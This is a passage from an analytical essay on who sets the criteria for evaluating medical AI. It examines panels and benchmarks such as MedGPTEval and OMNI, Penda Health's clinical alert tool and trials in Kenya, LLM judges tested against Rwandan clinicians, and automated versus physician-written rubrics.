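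### MedGPTEval: five experts and a scoring system

A much smaller panel set the criteria for MedGPTEval, a Chinese benchmark that Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Data Set and Benchmark (MedGPTEval) to Evaluate Responses From Large Language Models*. It had two clinicians, two computer specialists and a medical manager. They drew up criteria from published studies, then commented in rounds until they all agreed. The feedback was anonymous, but five people who worked as a team could probably guess easily who had written what. Xu, Lu and colleagues don't mention model outputs when describing these rounds.

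This panel decided more than IMPACT's did, because it also set the points. Of its 16 indicators, 13 assess the content of an answer and are worth up to 16 points in a multi-turn conversation. The other three assess how well a model handles rephrased questions. An answer can earn 1 point for accuracy and up to 2 for politeness, and it gets both politeness points if it contains at least three friendly keywords. To keep politeness from making up for medical errors, the panel added a veto under which an answer with a medical error loses all 8 points for professional quality, though it can still earn the other 8.

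The published totals don't seem to apply the veto, a sensible rule that clinicians and engineers had agreed on. On seven case reports, ChatGPT averaged 0.86 for accuracy, which suggests that one answer failed. That answer should have scored 0 for professional quality, but ChatGPT's total is the sum of its averages on the separate indicators.

The points also affected the ranking. The study's lead laboratory, in Shanghai, had built one of the three models, Dr PJ, which came first.

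| Average points in conversations | Maximum | ChatGPT | Dr PJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional quality | 8 | 6.30 | 6.25 |
| Social skills, such as tone and empathy | 5 | 4.26 | 4.70 |
| Use of context | 3 | 2.85 | 3.00 |
| Total | 16 | 13.41 | 13.95 |

On professional quality alone, ChatGPT would have been just ahead, though Dr PJ was slightly more accurate (0.94 against 0.91) and would probably have gained from the veto. These are old models, so the scores no longer matter much. The five clinicians rated the answers without knowing which model had written them, which protects the ratings from favouritism but not the choice of what to rate. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone outside the project reviewed that choice. A dated version of the criteria, from before anyone had seen Dr PJ's answers, would have removed the doubt about whether they were chosen to favour it.

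### OMNI: agreement on the tool, disagreement about the answers

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, October 2026) describes a tool for grading AI output about health across ten domains. The 23 panellists included physicians, pharmacists, psychologists, administrators and researchers in AI safety and health informatics. They worked by email over three rounds and marked up shared drafts. Unlike the other two panels, they received examples of AI output in every round.

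The panel substantially revised the draft, which had six broad areas, partly modelled on HealthBench and scored from −10 to +10. It made safety, empathy, recognition of uncertainty and avoidance of coerciveness (such as manipulation or flattery) separate domains. It replaced the scale with four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, so that raters had to take a side. Under the final wording, raters should also consider whether the AI asked for missing information, which is not explicit in any of IMPACT's subitems. The examples may have prompted this, but HealthBench already had criteria about seeking context.

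| | IMPACT | MedGPTEval | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 58, of whom 42 voted | 5 | 23 |
| Joint deliberation | At a symposium, mostly among people from Taiwan | In written rounds | In written rounds |
| Model outputs seen before agreement | None listed | None mentioned | Examples in each round |
| Rule for agreement | 70% "necessary" and 80% "relevant" | Unanimity | No substantive objection |

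Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may wrongly count silence or deference as agreement. All the panellists were investigators on the study, and the email rounds were not anonymous, so someone with a mild doubt about one domain might well have let it pass.

Fifteen clinicians then tried the tool on 250 outputs, including answers to health questions from Reddit, educational images and videos, and letters between doctors. Afterwards, all 15 said that the definitions and examples were appropriate and that they would use the tool again or recommend it, about half of them with minor changes.

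They agreed much less about the outputs. When two of them rated the same output on the same domain, they chose the same response only 31 to 53% of the time, depending on the type of output. Many of these differences were only between "agree" and "strongly agree". When Cornelisse and colleagues counted just the direction of the rating, agreement rose to between 59 and 80%. In the other 20 to 41% of comparisons, the two clinicians differed on whether the output met the standard or whether the domain applied.

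Some of this disagreement probably comes from the tool's instructions. Before scoring, each clinician has to imagine an expert's answer to use as the reference. A cautious doctor and a relaxed one will imagine different answers, and so apply the same definition of "safety" differently. Eight of the 15 clinicians said they were only "somewhat confident" in forming this reference. HealthBench's graders also disagreed mostly about particular cases. Thirteen of OMNI's 15 raters found a briefing with worked examples helpful, but Cornelisse and colleagues did not test whether it improved agreement.

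General domains also fit some tasks badly. When rating the letters between doctors, raters chose "not applicable" more than half the time for referencing and for avoidance of coerciveness. Twelve of the 15 saw value in adding domains for particular projects, and nine thought some projects could leave domains out. Someone would then have to choose the domains for each project, the kind of decision the panel was supposed to settle.

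### Giving a panel cases to rate

Formal consensus methods can address specific cases as well as general wording. The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which MacFarlane and Zierhut also describe, begins with written clinical scenarios. Working alone, experts rate each scenario from 1 to 9 for the balance of harm and benefit. They then meet for a day or two to discuss the ratings, and can change the scenarios or definitions before they rate everything again alone. The aim is to separate real differences of clinical judgement from disagreements caused by misunderstanding, unclear wording or fatigue, rather than to make everyone agree.

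A team could use model answers in place of the scenarios. If two physicians rated an answer about ibuprofen 3 and 8, the discussion might show that they had pictured different patients, and they could then revise the case or the criteria. If they still gave the same ratings after that, better wording would be unlikely to help, and the team could report the disagreement instead of averaging the scores. Developers could join the discussion to explain, for example, whether the product can ask questions.

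None of the three projects worked this way, and doing so would have taken more resources. IMPACT's panellists were unpaid volunteers in 12 countries and regions, and Yeh and colleagues give limited resources as one reason for holding a single vote. A meeting also lets dominant members sway the others, which Delphi studies are designed to prevent, although private ratings before and after the discussion would show whether people had moved towards the most senior member's view.

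## Kenya and Rwanda: criteria for clinics where the model is used

Most IMPACT panellists agreed that advice should be feasible and fit its setting, but a vote on general wording can't establish what a particular clinic is able to do. Penda Health, which runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, had to work this out in detail when it built AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work during a patient's visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool and its first large test. The researchers came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study.

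Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. As the officer fills in the record, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads it in the background and returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge, but they can still keep their decision. The rules for the colours work like a rubric that the model applies to the officer's work, so Penda had to decide which gaps and mistakes were serious enough to interrupt the officer.

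### Deciding what deserves a red alert

An earlier version of the tool gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team scored 100 of its outputs from 1 to 5, gave 64 of them full marks, and found none unsafe. Yet clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The team had scored the quality of the advice but had not measured whether it came at a time when clinicians would act on it.

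For the new version, Penda's clinical quality team wrote the specifications and the standards the tool had to meet, then tested it with the company's IT staff. Clinicians tried it in live tests and later commented through surveys and online discussions. Penda's staff also watched clinicians at work in every clinic.

| Early design | Problem in use | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The check ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy | The clinician had often explained the plan already and found it awkward to take back | The check runs when the clinician leaves a field, such as diagnosis |
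| Acknowledging a red alert started another check | Alerts repeated while the clinician was still writing | Acknowledging an alert no longer starts a check |
| Gaps in the patient's history often produced red alerts | Clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically | A more lenient threshold |
| Only red alerts appeared | Moderate problems went unmentioned, and clinicians waited in case an alert was coming | A yellow bell and a green tick |
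| Some alerts asked for tests that Penda didn't have | Clinicians could not act on them | New instructions for the model |
| Replies slowed down when many clinicians were working | Advice came too late | Faster software, with replies in under three seconds on average |

Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, still produced a red alert, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Penda set these thresholds by writing explanations and examples into the model's instructions, so it could change a criterion with a few sentences, without retraining the model.

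The change to the history threshold is the most debatable. Korom and colleagues accept that the missing details were reasonable things to ask for. An outside reviewer might say that Penda fitted the criterion to what its clinicians already did, much as the EvalGen participants may have lowered a standard to suit their model. But adding alerts has a drawback that adding lines to a rubric doesn't, because clinicians who see too many alerts stop reading them, including those about vital signs. It is hard to know how many is too many until people use the tool.

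The clinicians on the quality team were co-designers because they helped set the goal and the criteria and could change both. The clinical officers who received the alerts were closer to consultants, since Penda's teams decided what to do with the officers' comments.

### Fewer errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The comparison covers 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579.

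OpenAI recruited 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The raters learned what resources the clinics had and saw, for each score, an example that three of the investigators had agreed on. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error.

The main results come from the seven weeks after a one-month induction period. The error rates in the table are calculated from the published reductions.

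| Type of error | Rate without the tool, main period | Rate with the tool, main period | Relative reduction, main period | Relative reduction, first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 16.7% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 13.8% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% | 4.3% |

Physician raters found treatment errors in about half of the visits even when clinicians had the tool. These rates are rough, because two raters of the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). The difference between the groups is more reliable, since the raters were blinded and their inconsistency would have affected both groups.

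However, the physicians judged the care only from written records. The tool encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Fuller notes can make the same care look better, and reviewers can't spot a symptom that the clinician missed and so never recorded. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, used a stronger design at two clinics in Nigeria. Physicians there examined and treated the same patients as the health workers, then assessed the plans the workers had made before and after receiving a model's feedback, without knowing which was which.

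When staff phoned Penda patients eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Only about 39% of patients answered. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

### Separating the tool from the coaching

Clinicians with the tool also received more support from their managers. In the first month they had only initial training, and they left almost as many red alerts unresolved as the other group, for whom the software recorded alerts without showing them. From March, Penda appointed experienced users at each clinic to help colleagues, coached individual clinicians, and told each one how they ranked on unresolved alerts. The share of visits that ended with a red alert then fell to 20% in the tool group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

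The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors also grew after the first month, when both had been small enough to be due to chance. Korom and colleagues see this as evidence for the value of active support. The support probably did help, but Penda had also made the software faster and revised its instructions during that month, and clinicians had had time to get used to it. The coaching might have improved care without the tool, because it included discussions of real cases and advice to write notes during the visit.

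Nobody coached the other group, so the main results measure the tool and the coaching together. A third group with coaching but no alerts would have shown how much each contributed. Ranking clinicians on unresolved alerts may also have affected the records, since a clinician can sometimes clear an alert by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the patient's treatment.

### The randomised trial

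A mostly different group of researchers tested the same tool in a trial that began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, covers 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Penda added no incentives to use the tool, so the trial comes closer than the first study to measuring the tool's effect alone. Still, some officers in the comparison group may have used the tool and received coaching a few weeks earlier.

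The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases met the definition.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no clear benefit, though it doesn't rule out a modest one. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000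 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The records improved again, this time without a coaching campaign. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they rated the diagnosis or treatment plan as appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Running the model cost about four US cents per patient.

The six physicians also reviewed 1,000 visits with red alerts. They considered 92% of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and judged the clinical officer's response unjustified in 716 visits. Officers had completely disregarded the advice in only 232 visits, so in at least 484 of the 716 they had followed it at least partly. Local experts and the local clinicians who see the patients evidently disagreed about how to respond to the alerts.

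Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that a yellow alert about a baby's fast heart rate had led her to find a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. She also said the tool's recommendations are helpful about half the time and rarely wrong the rest of the time. An alert can therefore be safe and appropriate without being useful to the person who receives it. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, so for them usefulness deserves its own criterion.

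### LLM judges and local clinicians in Rwanda

Physicians take a long time to review thousands of records and alerts, so health organisations have good reason to try LLM judges. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five LLM judges against six clinicians in Rwanda. Both groups rated answers written by people and by models to questions from community health workers, who provide basic care in their own districts, often without formal clinical training.

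The questions probably came from an earlier project involving several of the same researchers, which Rutunda, Williams and colleagues describe in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. In that project, 101 community health workers in four districts contributed 5,609 questions. Local clinicians and five models answered them, and experts rated 524 question-and-answer pairs. The workers recorded their questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, and the team transcribed and translated them into English.

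Williams and colleagues used 11 criteria adapted from the Med-PaLM 2 study. These are probably the 11 in a guide by PATH, the non-profit where Williams and Mateen work. Nine of them largely overlap with Med-PaLM's axes, including reasoning, omissions, possible harm and demographic bias. The other two are clear communication and understanding of local context.

The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on four of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 was consistently too harsh and Gemini 2.5 Pro too lenient. The judges also missed demographic biases that local doctors had noticed. Combining several judges into a "jury" improved agreement on only one more criterion. A jury can offset harsh scores with lenient ones, but it can't add local knowledge that all the models lack.

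The judges did considerably worse in Kinyarwanda and gave less value for money. The cost may have risen partly because models split less common languages into more pieces and providers charge by the piece. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study with a similar design, reports that models in Rwanda outscored local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale, but that the models also did worse in Kinyarwanda, losing 0.2 to 0.3 points. A team that tests only in English could therefore overestimate both the model and the judge.

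The clinicians were themselves inconsistent, so disagreeing with them does not prove that any of the five judges was wrong. *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* suggests that researchers may need to rethink what "correct" means when the standard is a group of experts who often disagree. A judge that differs from the clinicians about reasoning might sometimes be right, but this is less likely for local context, where the clinicians know facts that are not in the text. Newer judges may also do better, since these models are more than a year old.

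### PATH's playbook

PATH's *Designing Trust* (2025) is a guide for organisations that want to build their own tests of medical AI. It draws on projects in Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and one of its aims is to empower local people to shape AI tools. The table shows who makes each of the six decisions in an evaluation that follows the guide.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Goal | The project team, after learning about health workers' needs |
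| Cases | Health workers write them, and the project team selects a representative sample |
| Criteria | The investigators, who choose from the 11 and adapt them |
| Weights | The investigators, who decide which abilities matter most |
| Scoring | Local clinicians give the scores, under rules that the guide suggests |
| Pass mark | The guide doesn't set one or say who should |

Local health workers shape the cases far more than in most medical tests. In Kenya, 145 nurses wrote down situations from their own practice and the questions they would have asked a doctor. They used a template nurses already use to hand over patients: situation, background, assessment and request. Fifty-one clinicians from the same regions then answered 5,107 of these questions.

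The guide recommends that the clinicians who score answers be licensed, come from the area where the study takes place and have at least three to five years' experience in the local health system. They practise on at least ten cases before they start. Two of them score each answer separately without knowing its source. If their scores differ by more than one point, they discuss the difference, and if they still can't agree, a third clinician, usually more senior, decides.

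These clinicians have less say over the criteria. The guide tells teams to run a pilot and use the feedback to improve the evaluation, so a clinician could point out a missing criterion. But an appendix by two researchers at the University of Birmingham leaves the choice of criteria to the investigators. For a tool that summarises medical knowledge, for example, it says a team might rank knowledge and medical consensus above demographic bias. This ranking may be sensible for some tools, but a Rwandan doctor who had noticed bias in the answers might object, and under the guide that doctor has no vote on the criteria.

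The investigators may be local clinicians, in which case the division matters less. If they aren't, a team could ask the panel to mark the criteria it considers essential before the investigators choose, then ask it after the pilot what is missing from the list. Each round might take an hour. PATH's own guide warns against involving users only at the beginning.

### What a distant panel would not know

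Suppose a community health worker asks the model about a three-year-old with a high fever who has just had a convulsion. A panel in another country might require only immediate referral to hospital, so an answer with no other advice would get full marks. A local clinician might know that the hospital is three hours away, that severe malaria is common in the district, and that the worker has a malaria medicine. The clinician could then add a criterion that the answer include instructions to give the first dose before the family leaves.

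Penda's clinicians asked for advice that recommended locally available drugs and followed Kenyan guidelines, for example on meningitis and heart attacks. One complained that the tool gave red alerts for injections even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting too much to keep medicine down. An engineer might have thought the alert reasonable, since tablets are usually safer and cheaper.

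Some evidence also suggests that local knowledge affects the quality of answers. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, Kenyan clinicians' answers were reliably good on only two criteria, relevance to the context and avoidance of demographic bias. The strongest model overall, o3, led the other models on most criteria but not on these two. But the models' answers were more accurate and safer than the clinicians', and cost at most 1.7 US cents each, compared with 3.35 dollars for a clinician's. Local clinicians may therefore be most useful for writing and checking the criteria that depend on the setting.

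A single score for "understanding of local context" doesn't capture much of what clinicians know. An LLM judge can't infer from that phrase which drugs a health post stocks, but it could probably check whether an answer mentions a first dose before the patient travels. Specific criteria need more upkeep, though, because drug supplies change and a criterion written for one district may be wrong for another.

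Local practice can also be a poor standard. Before Penda introduced automatic reminders in 2019 and 2020, its clinicians followed national guidelines about 40% of the time, the same as the national average. In the randomised trial, more than three-quarters of patients with fever in both groups received antibiotics, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit is deeply ingrained. A local panel might treat such a habit as normal. When clinicians ask for a more lenient criterion, a team should find out whether the clinic can't do something or just doesn't usually do it. Penda clearly can't run a test it doesn't have. Short patient histories could have either explanation, and physicians from elsewhere might help to settle which.

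### The part patients played

Patients reported outcomes in both Kenyan studies but apparently had no part in setting the criteria. Korom and colleagues describe clinicians, quality staff and engineers setting the alert thresholds. In the trial, researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, but physicians decided what counted as treatment failure. Satisfaction was the same in both groups among the 826 patients who answered questions about it.

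In Rwanda, community health workers wrote the questions and clinicians judged the answers. PATH's guide uses "user" to mean a health worker, and its examples of people to consult include researchers, clinicians and public health representatives, but not patients. A planned study, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models for assisting community health*, will check experts' judgments against what happens to patients. Panels of general practitioners will judge whether a model was right to refer someone to a clinic, first from a recording of the visit and then with information from five or 14 days later. Members of the public did rate answers in AfriMed-QA, but they didn't choose the criteria.

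One practical reason for this arrangement is that these tools advise health workers, and patients never see the advice. Patients' satisfaction can also conflict with good care. At Penda, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. If the team had counted staying with Penda as a success, it might have rewarded unnecessary prescriptions.

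But patients know things that clinicians can only guess at. Patients paid cash for about 44% of the visits in Penda's first study, so an alert that recommends another test may cost them money. They could say whether they would pay for the test, skip it, or buy fewer of the medicines instead. Families could also say when they would refuse a long journey to hospital, for example because nobody can look after the other children. A team could ask a small group of patients about these choices before it decides which alerts should be red.

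## Can a language model write the criteria instead?

Meetings, panels and reviews take hours of clinicians' time, whereas a language model can look up the guidelines on a patient's question and draft a detailed rubric in under a minute. If the draft is good enough, a team could leave clinicians out, or ask them only to check it. This is a stronger challenge to co-design than the usual complaint about cost, because someone who agrees that detailed criteria matter could still argue that people don't need to write them.

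### From a question to a rubric in six steps

In *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes a new rubric for each medical question. The system uses one open-weight model, Llama 3.3, to do six tasks in turn.

1. It turns the question into three to five web searches, limited to trusted medical sites.
2. It condenses the best results into a summary of the evidence, noting warning signs and conflicts between sources.
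3. It splits the summary into single facts, such as a dose or a reason to avoid a drug.
4. It infers what the person knows and how they feel, picks a suitable tone, and lists medical details that the question leaves out.
5. It drafts criteria from steps 3 and 4, each worth between −10 and 10 points.
6. It audits the draft, adding missing facts, removing unsupported criteria and merging similar ones.

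The sites include the World Health Organization, the British National Formulary (a guide to medicines), the Mayo Clinic and PubMed (an index of medical research). Most of the others are British or American, so the system would be unlikely to find information about what a health post in Rwanda has in stock.

For the ibuprofen question, the system would probably find the interaction with lisinopril and suggest asking about kidney disease. Its instructions allow 4 to 7 points for covering the patient's circumstances, so it could give that criterion 4 points or 6. In the worked example at the start, that difference alone changed which answer ranked first. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how much the scores depend on the weights.

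They print one complete rubric, for a 74-year-old with mild heart trouble who asks how long they can expect to live. Some of its criteria are sensible, such as asking what kind of heart trouble the person has (8 points). But it also awards 5 points for acknowledging that cardiovascular disease is a major cause of death in both women and men, which reads like general public health information and would hardly help this person. Some criteria also overlap, so an answer that asks no questions misses the points for asking and then loses 4 more for not asking.

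### How much of the physicians' rubrics it covers

Chen and colleagues compared the generated rubrics with physicians' rubrics for 254 HealthBench conversations. They split the physicians' criteria into single requirements and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the generated rubric included each one.

coverage = (physicians' requirements that the generated rubric includes) / (all the physicians' requirements)

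precision = (generated criteria that the physicians' rubric supports) / (all generated criteria)

They also took good answers and changed one critical fact in each. The last column of the table shows how often an LLM judge scored the good answer above the altered one.

| Rubric | Coverage | Precision | Good answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 18.5% |
| The same general criteria for every question | 4.2% | 28.6% | 27.8% |
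| Llama 3.3 in one step | 6.3% | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-4o in one step | 40.8% | 28.0% | 30.4% |
| The six-step system | 50.2% | 29.2% | 38.2% |

With the six-step system's rubrics, the judge never scored the altered answer higher, but it scored the two answers equally in almost 62% of pairs. Nobody ran this test with the physicians' rubrics, so it is unclear whether those rubrics would have caught more errors.

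The coverage figures are rough because they depend on which model does the judging. With two other models as judges, the six-step system's coverage was 41% and 43%, and with one of them the general criteria's coverage rose from 4% to 29%. The system still had the highest coverage with both. On Chinese questions, its coverage was 32%. The models that wrote the rubrics are old, and current ones would probably do better.

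A second physician's rubric might also cover only about half of the first physician's requirements, though Chen and colleagues did not measure this. For replies to patients, Seegmiller and colleagues found that another clinician's reply was no better as a first draft than a good model's. The low precision is also hard to interpret. About 71% of the generated criteria have no support in the physicians' rubrics. Some of these are padding, like the one about women and men, but others may be good points that the physicians missed, and clinicians would have to read them to find out.

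### What the test used physicians' criteria for

Physicians' criteria were the reference for measuring coverage and precision. In a further experiment, a small model answered the 254 questions and then revised its answers with help from different rubrics. A judge scored the answers before and after revision against the same physicians' criteria.

| Help with the revision | Gain in percentage points |
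|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own critique | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o's rubric | 6.7 |
| The six-step system's rubric | 9.2 |
| The physicians' rubric | 15.2 |

The comparison favours the physicians' rubric because the same criteria were used both to guide the revision and to mark it, which is why Chen and colleagues present it as an upper limit. The automatic rubric still helped, but it added only 3.7 points to what the model achieved by criticising itself.

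Chen and colleagues needed the physicians' criteria to tell a rubric that covers half of what matters from one that covers a tenth. A team could still have physicians write criteria for 254 conversations, check a model's criteria against them, and let the model write criteria for the next 100,000. Laboratories often do something similar when they check a cheap instrument against an expensive one and then use the cheap one. But the check would apply only to similar conversations, and physicians would have to write new criteria from time to time as guidelines and models change.

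The test can also underrate the model. If a physician forgets to require a question about diuretics and the model includes that requirement, the model's precision goes down. Because the test treats physicians' rubrics as complete, it cannot show that a model has improved on them.

### Two designs that leave the main decisions to clinicians

Two other benchmarks from 2026 use models to help with criteria but give clinicians much more control. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* describes 1,536 items in Chinese with 6,411 criteria, which physicians wrote and a model audited. Fourteen clinicians had separate roles. Seven specialists wrote the criteria, two reviewers settled disputes, two advisers defined the scope and the principles for writing criteria, and three verifiers checked the evidence and whether it applied to the case. Clinicians with a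 direct conflict of interest over a criterion took no part in the final decision on it.

The model compares each criterion with a library of about 40,000 guidelines, textbooks and similar documents. It classifies the evidence as supporting the criterion, insufficient, or not applicable to this patient. The last category matters because a criterion can cite a genuine guideline for the wrong age group or the wrong type of test. The physicians revise the criterion and resubmit it until the evidence supports it. The model does not decide which criteria the benchmark includes.

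But evidence can't settle every question about scoring, such as whether an answer should earn points for citing a source. Some criteria in the benchmark require an answer to state the relevant rule and name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompts only asked for an interpretation of the case. On average, the ten models earned 0.165 of the available points on these criteria, compared with 0.366 for applying the evidence correctly. The researchers defend the criteria by arguing that a named source lets a clinician check the advice. That is reasonable, but a busy clinician who only wants correct advice might just as reasonably give the source no points.

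*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* has far more criteria, 17,688, based on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat behind the nose. Three radiation oncologists agreed what a good answer should achieve in each of six phases of care, from first tests to follow-up, and turned these aims into templates. A model then helped to fill in the templates with facts from each patient's record. For example, a template might require an answer to give the tumour's stage, and the model would add the patient's stage and the scan findings that support it. This reduced the specialists' work, but they still reviewed all the resulting criteria, and reading them once would take about 98 hours even at 20 seconds each.

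The table shows who made each of the six decisions in an evaluation.

| Decision | Six-step system | Evidence-traceable benchmark | Cancer-care benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Researchers | Physicians, with two advisers setting the scope | Researchers, with oncologists setting the aims for each phase |
| Cases | Taken from existing benchmarks | Physicians | Researchers, from patients' records |
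| Criteria | Model | Specialists, after a model's audit | Oncologists, with a model filling in details |
| Weights | Model, within set ranges | Physicians, by clinical importance | Equal |
| Scoring | LLM judge | LLM judge, checked by physicians | LLM judge, checked by physicians |
| Pass mark | None | None | None |

Both benchmarks show that clinicians can keep control of the criteria while a model does much of the checking or copying. But neither is clearly an example of co-design, because the studies don't describe how clinicians and technical staff settled disagreements.

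### Where the judges fall short

In the cancer-care benchmark, three physicians graded 108 answers using the same criteria as the LLM judge. They agreed with the judge on 80.1% of judgements on average, and with one another on 84.0%.

The judge agreed with physicians almost as often as physicians agreed with one another on decision quality, use of evidence and assessment of the patient's current state, with a difference of at most 1.3 percentage points. The overall gap of nearly four points must therefore come mainly from the other two areas, safety and claims that the record doesn't support. The judge's agreement with physicians was highest in these two areas, at 91.2% and 84.8%, so a team that looked only at those figures might trust the judge most where its agreement falls furthest below that between physicians.

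In a similar check of the evidence-traceable benchmark, three physicians who had not helped write the criteria graded 159 items. The judge's kappa against their majority vote was 0.86 overall but 0.70 on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly. The physicians also agreed least with one another on that question, so part of the difficulty probably comes from the criteria or the cases.

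The cancer-care benchmark also provides indirect evidence about whether a model could have chosen the oncologists' aims. The researchers gave 30 models the same records with either a specific request, such as to determine the stage of the cancer, or a general one to assess the patient and decide the next step. The quality of decisions was lower with the general request for all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points out of 100. In one example, a model included a biopsy to confirm the diagnosis when given the specific request but left it out when given the general one. The model could evidently recommend a biopsy but had not picked it out as important. Writing criteria requires this kind of selection, although a model might be more thorough when asked for a checklist than when asked for advice.

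### The argument from superior ability

Some people would say that models don't need to match physicians' criteria because they are now better at medicine than physicians. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The system's lead is very large, although, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, the physicians worked alone, without the specialist teams a hospital might call on, and a simulation can't show whether patients would do better.

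Singhal, at OpenAI, also believes that some models grade answers better than the average physician. If models are better than physicians at both diagnosing and grading, it seems odd to have physicians write the criteria.

But the rules of chess define what counts as winning, whereas in medicine someone has to decide. In the Microsoft study, physicians had a large part in that decision. They wrote the five-point scale that an LLM judge used to compare each diagnosis with the published one, according to an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). A score of 4 counted as correct even if a secondary detail was missing, because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. This rule is sensible if a diagnosis is meant to guide treatment, but parents who want to know whether a child's disease could affect their next baby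 might need the missing detail.

The choice between versions of the system is another example. Nori and colleagues report that one version was right in 79.9% of cases and spent an estimated 2,397 dollars per case on visits and tests. Another was right in 85.5% and spent 7,184 dollars. The more accurate version therefore costs about 85,000 dollars for each additional correct diagnosis:

(7,184 − 2,397) / (0.855 − 0.799) ≈ 85,500

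In the 2026 results, the cheaper version scored 81%, only two points behind, so the choice is easier now. But a hospital can't use the system's diagnostic accuracy, however high, to decide how much an extra correct diagnosis is worth.

Skill at reaching an answer is thus different from the authority to decide what goals it should serve. A surgeon may be the best person to perform an operation and still need the patient's consent. Clinicians' diagnostic skill likewise doesn't entitle them to decide whether a man with pancreatic cancer should hear survival figures. The case for including them in decisions about goals rests more on their knowledge of patients and clinics and their responsibility for care. Patients have at least as good a claim to be included, but few of the projects described so far have recognised it.

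### Whether models can state values too

A defender of automation could reply that models are good at questions of value as well as questions of fact. A model has probably learned from more patients' accounts of illness than a doctor hears in a career, and it has no professional habits to defend. It might list what patients care about more completely than three oncologists would.

A little evidence supports this. When Chen and colleagues removed step 4 of their system, which infers the person's needs, coverage fell by 14.6 percentage points, whereas removing step 3, which splits the evidence into facts, lowered it by only 0.4. The needs the model inferred evidently matched many of the physicians' criteria. But step 4 covers both tone and missing medical details, and knowing which details to ask for is partly a clinical skill. The researchers also included step 4 because they had already decided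 that a good answer should take account of tone and missing details. In the experiment with dietitians, models without that instruction wrote no criteria about asking the user questions, at least before being given any answers.

Listing values is also easier than choosing between them. The rubric for the 74-year-old with heart trouble awards 10 points for not predicting a specific life expectancy without enough information. Another physician might reward an answer that gives the average for people of that age and explains how heart trouble could change it, because the person may be trying to plan their finances. A model could probably describe both views fairly, and it might even be able to predict which one a group of clinicians, developers and patients would choose after a discussion. If its predictions were accurate, the group could approve most of them quickly and spend its meetings on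 the rest. Its members would still need the power to overrule the model, since the result affects them or their patients.

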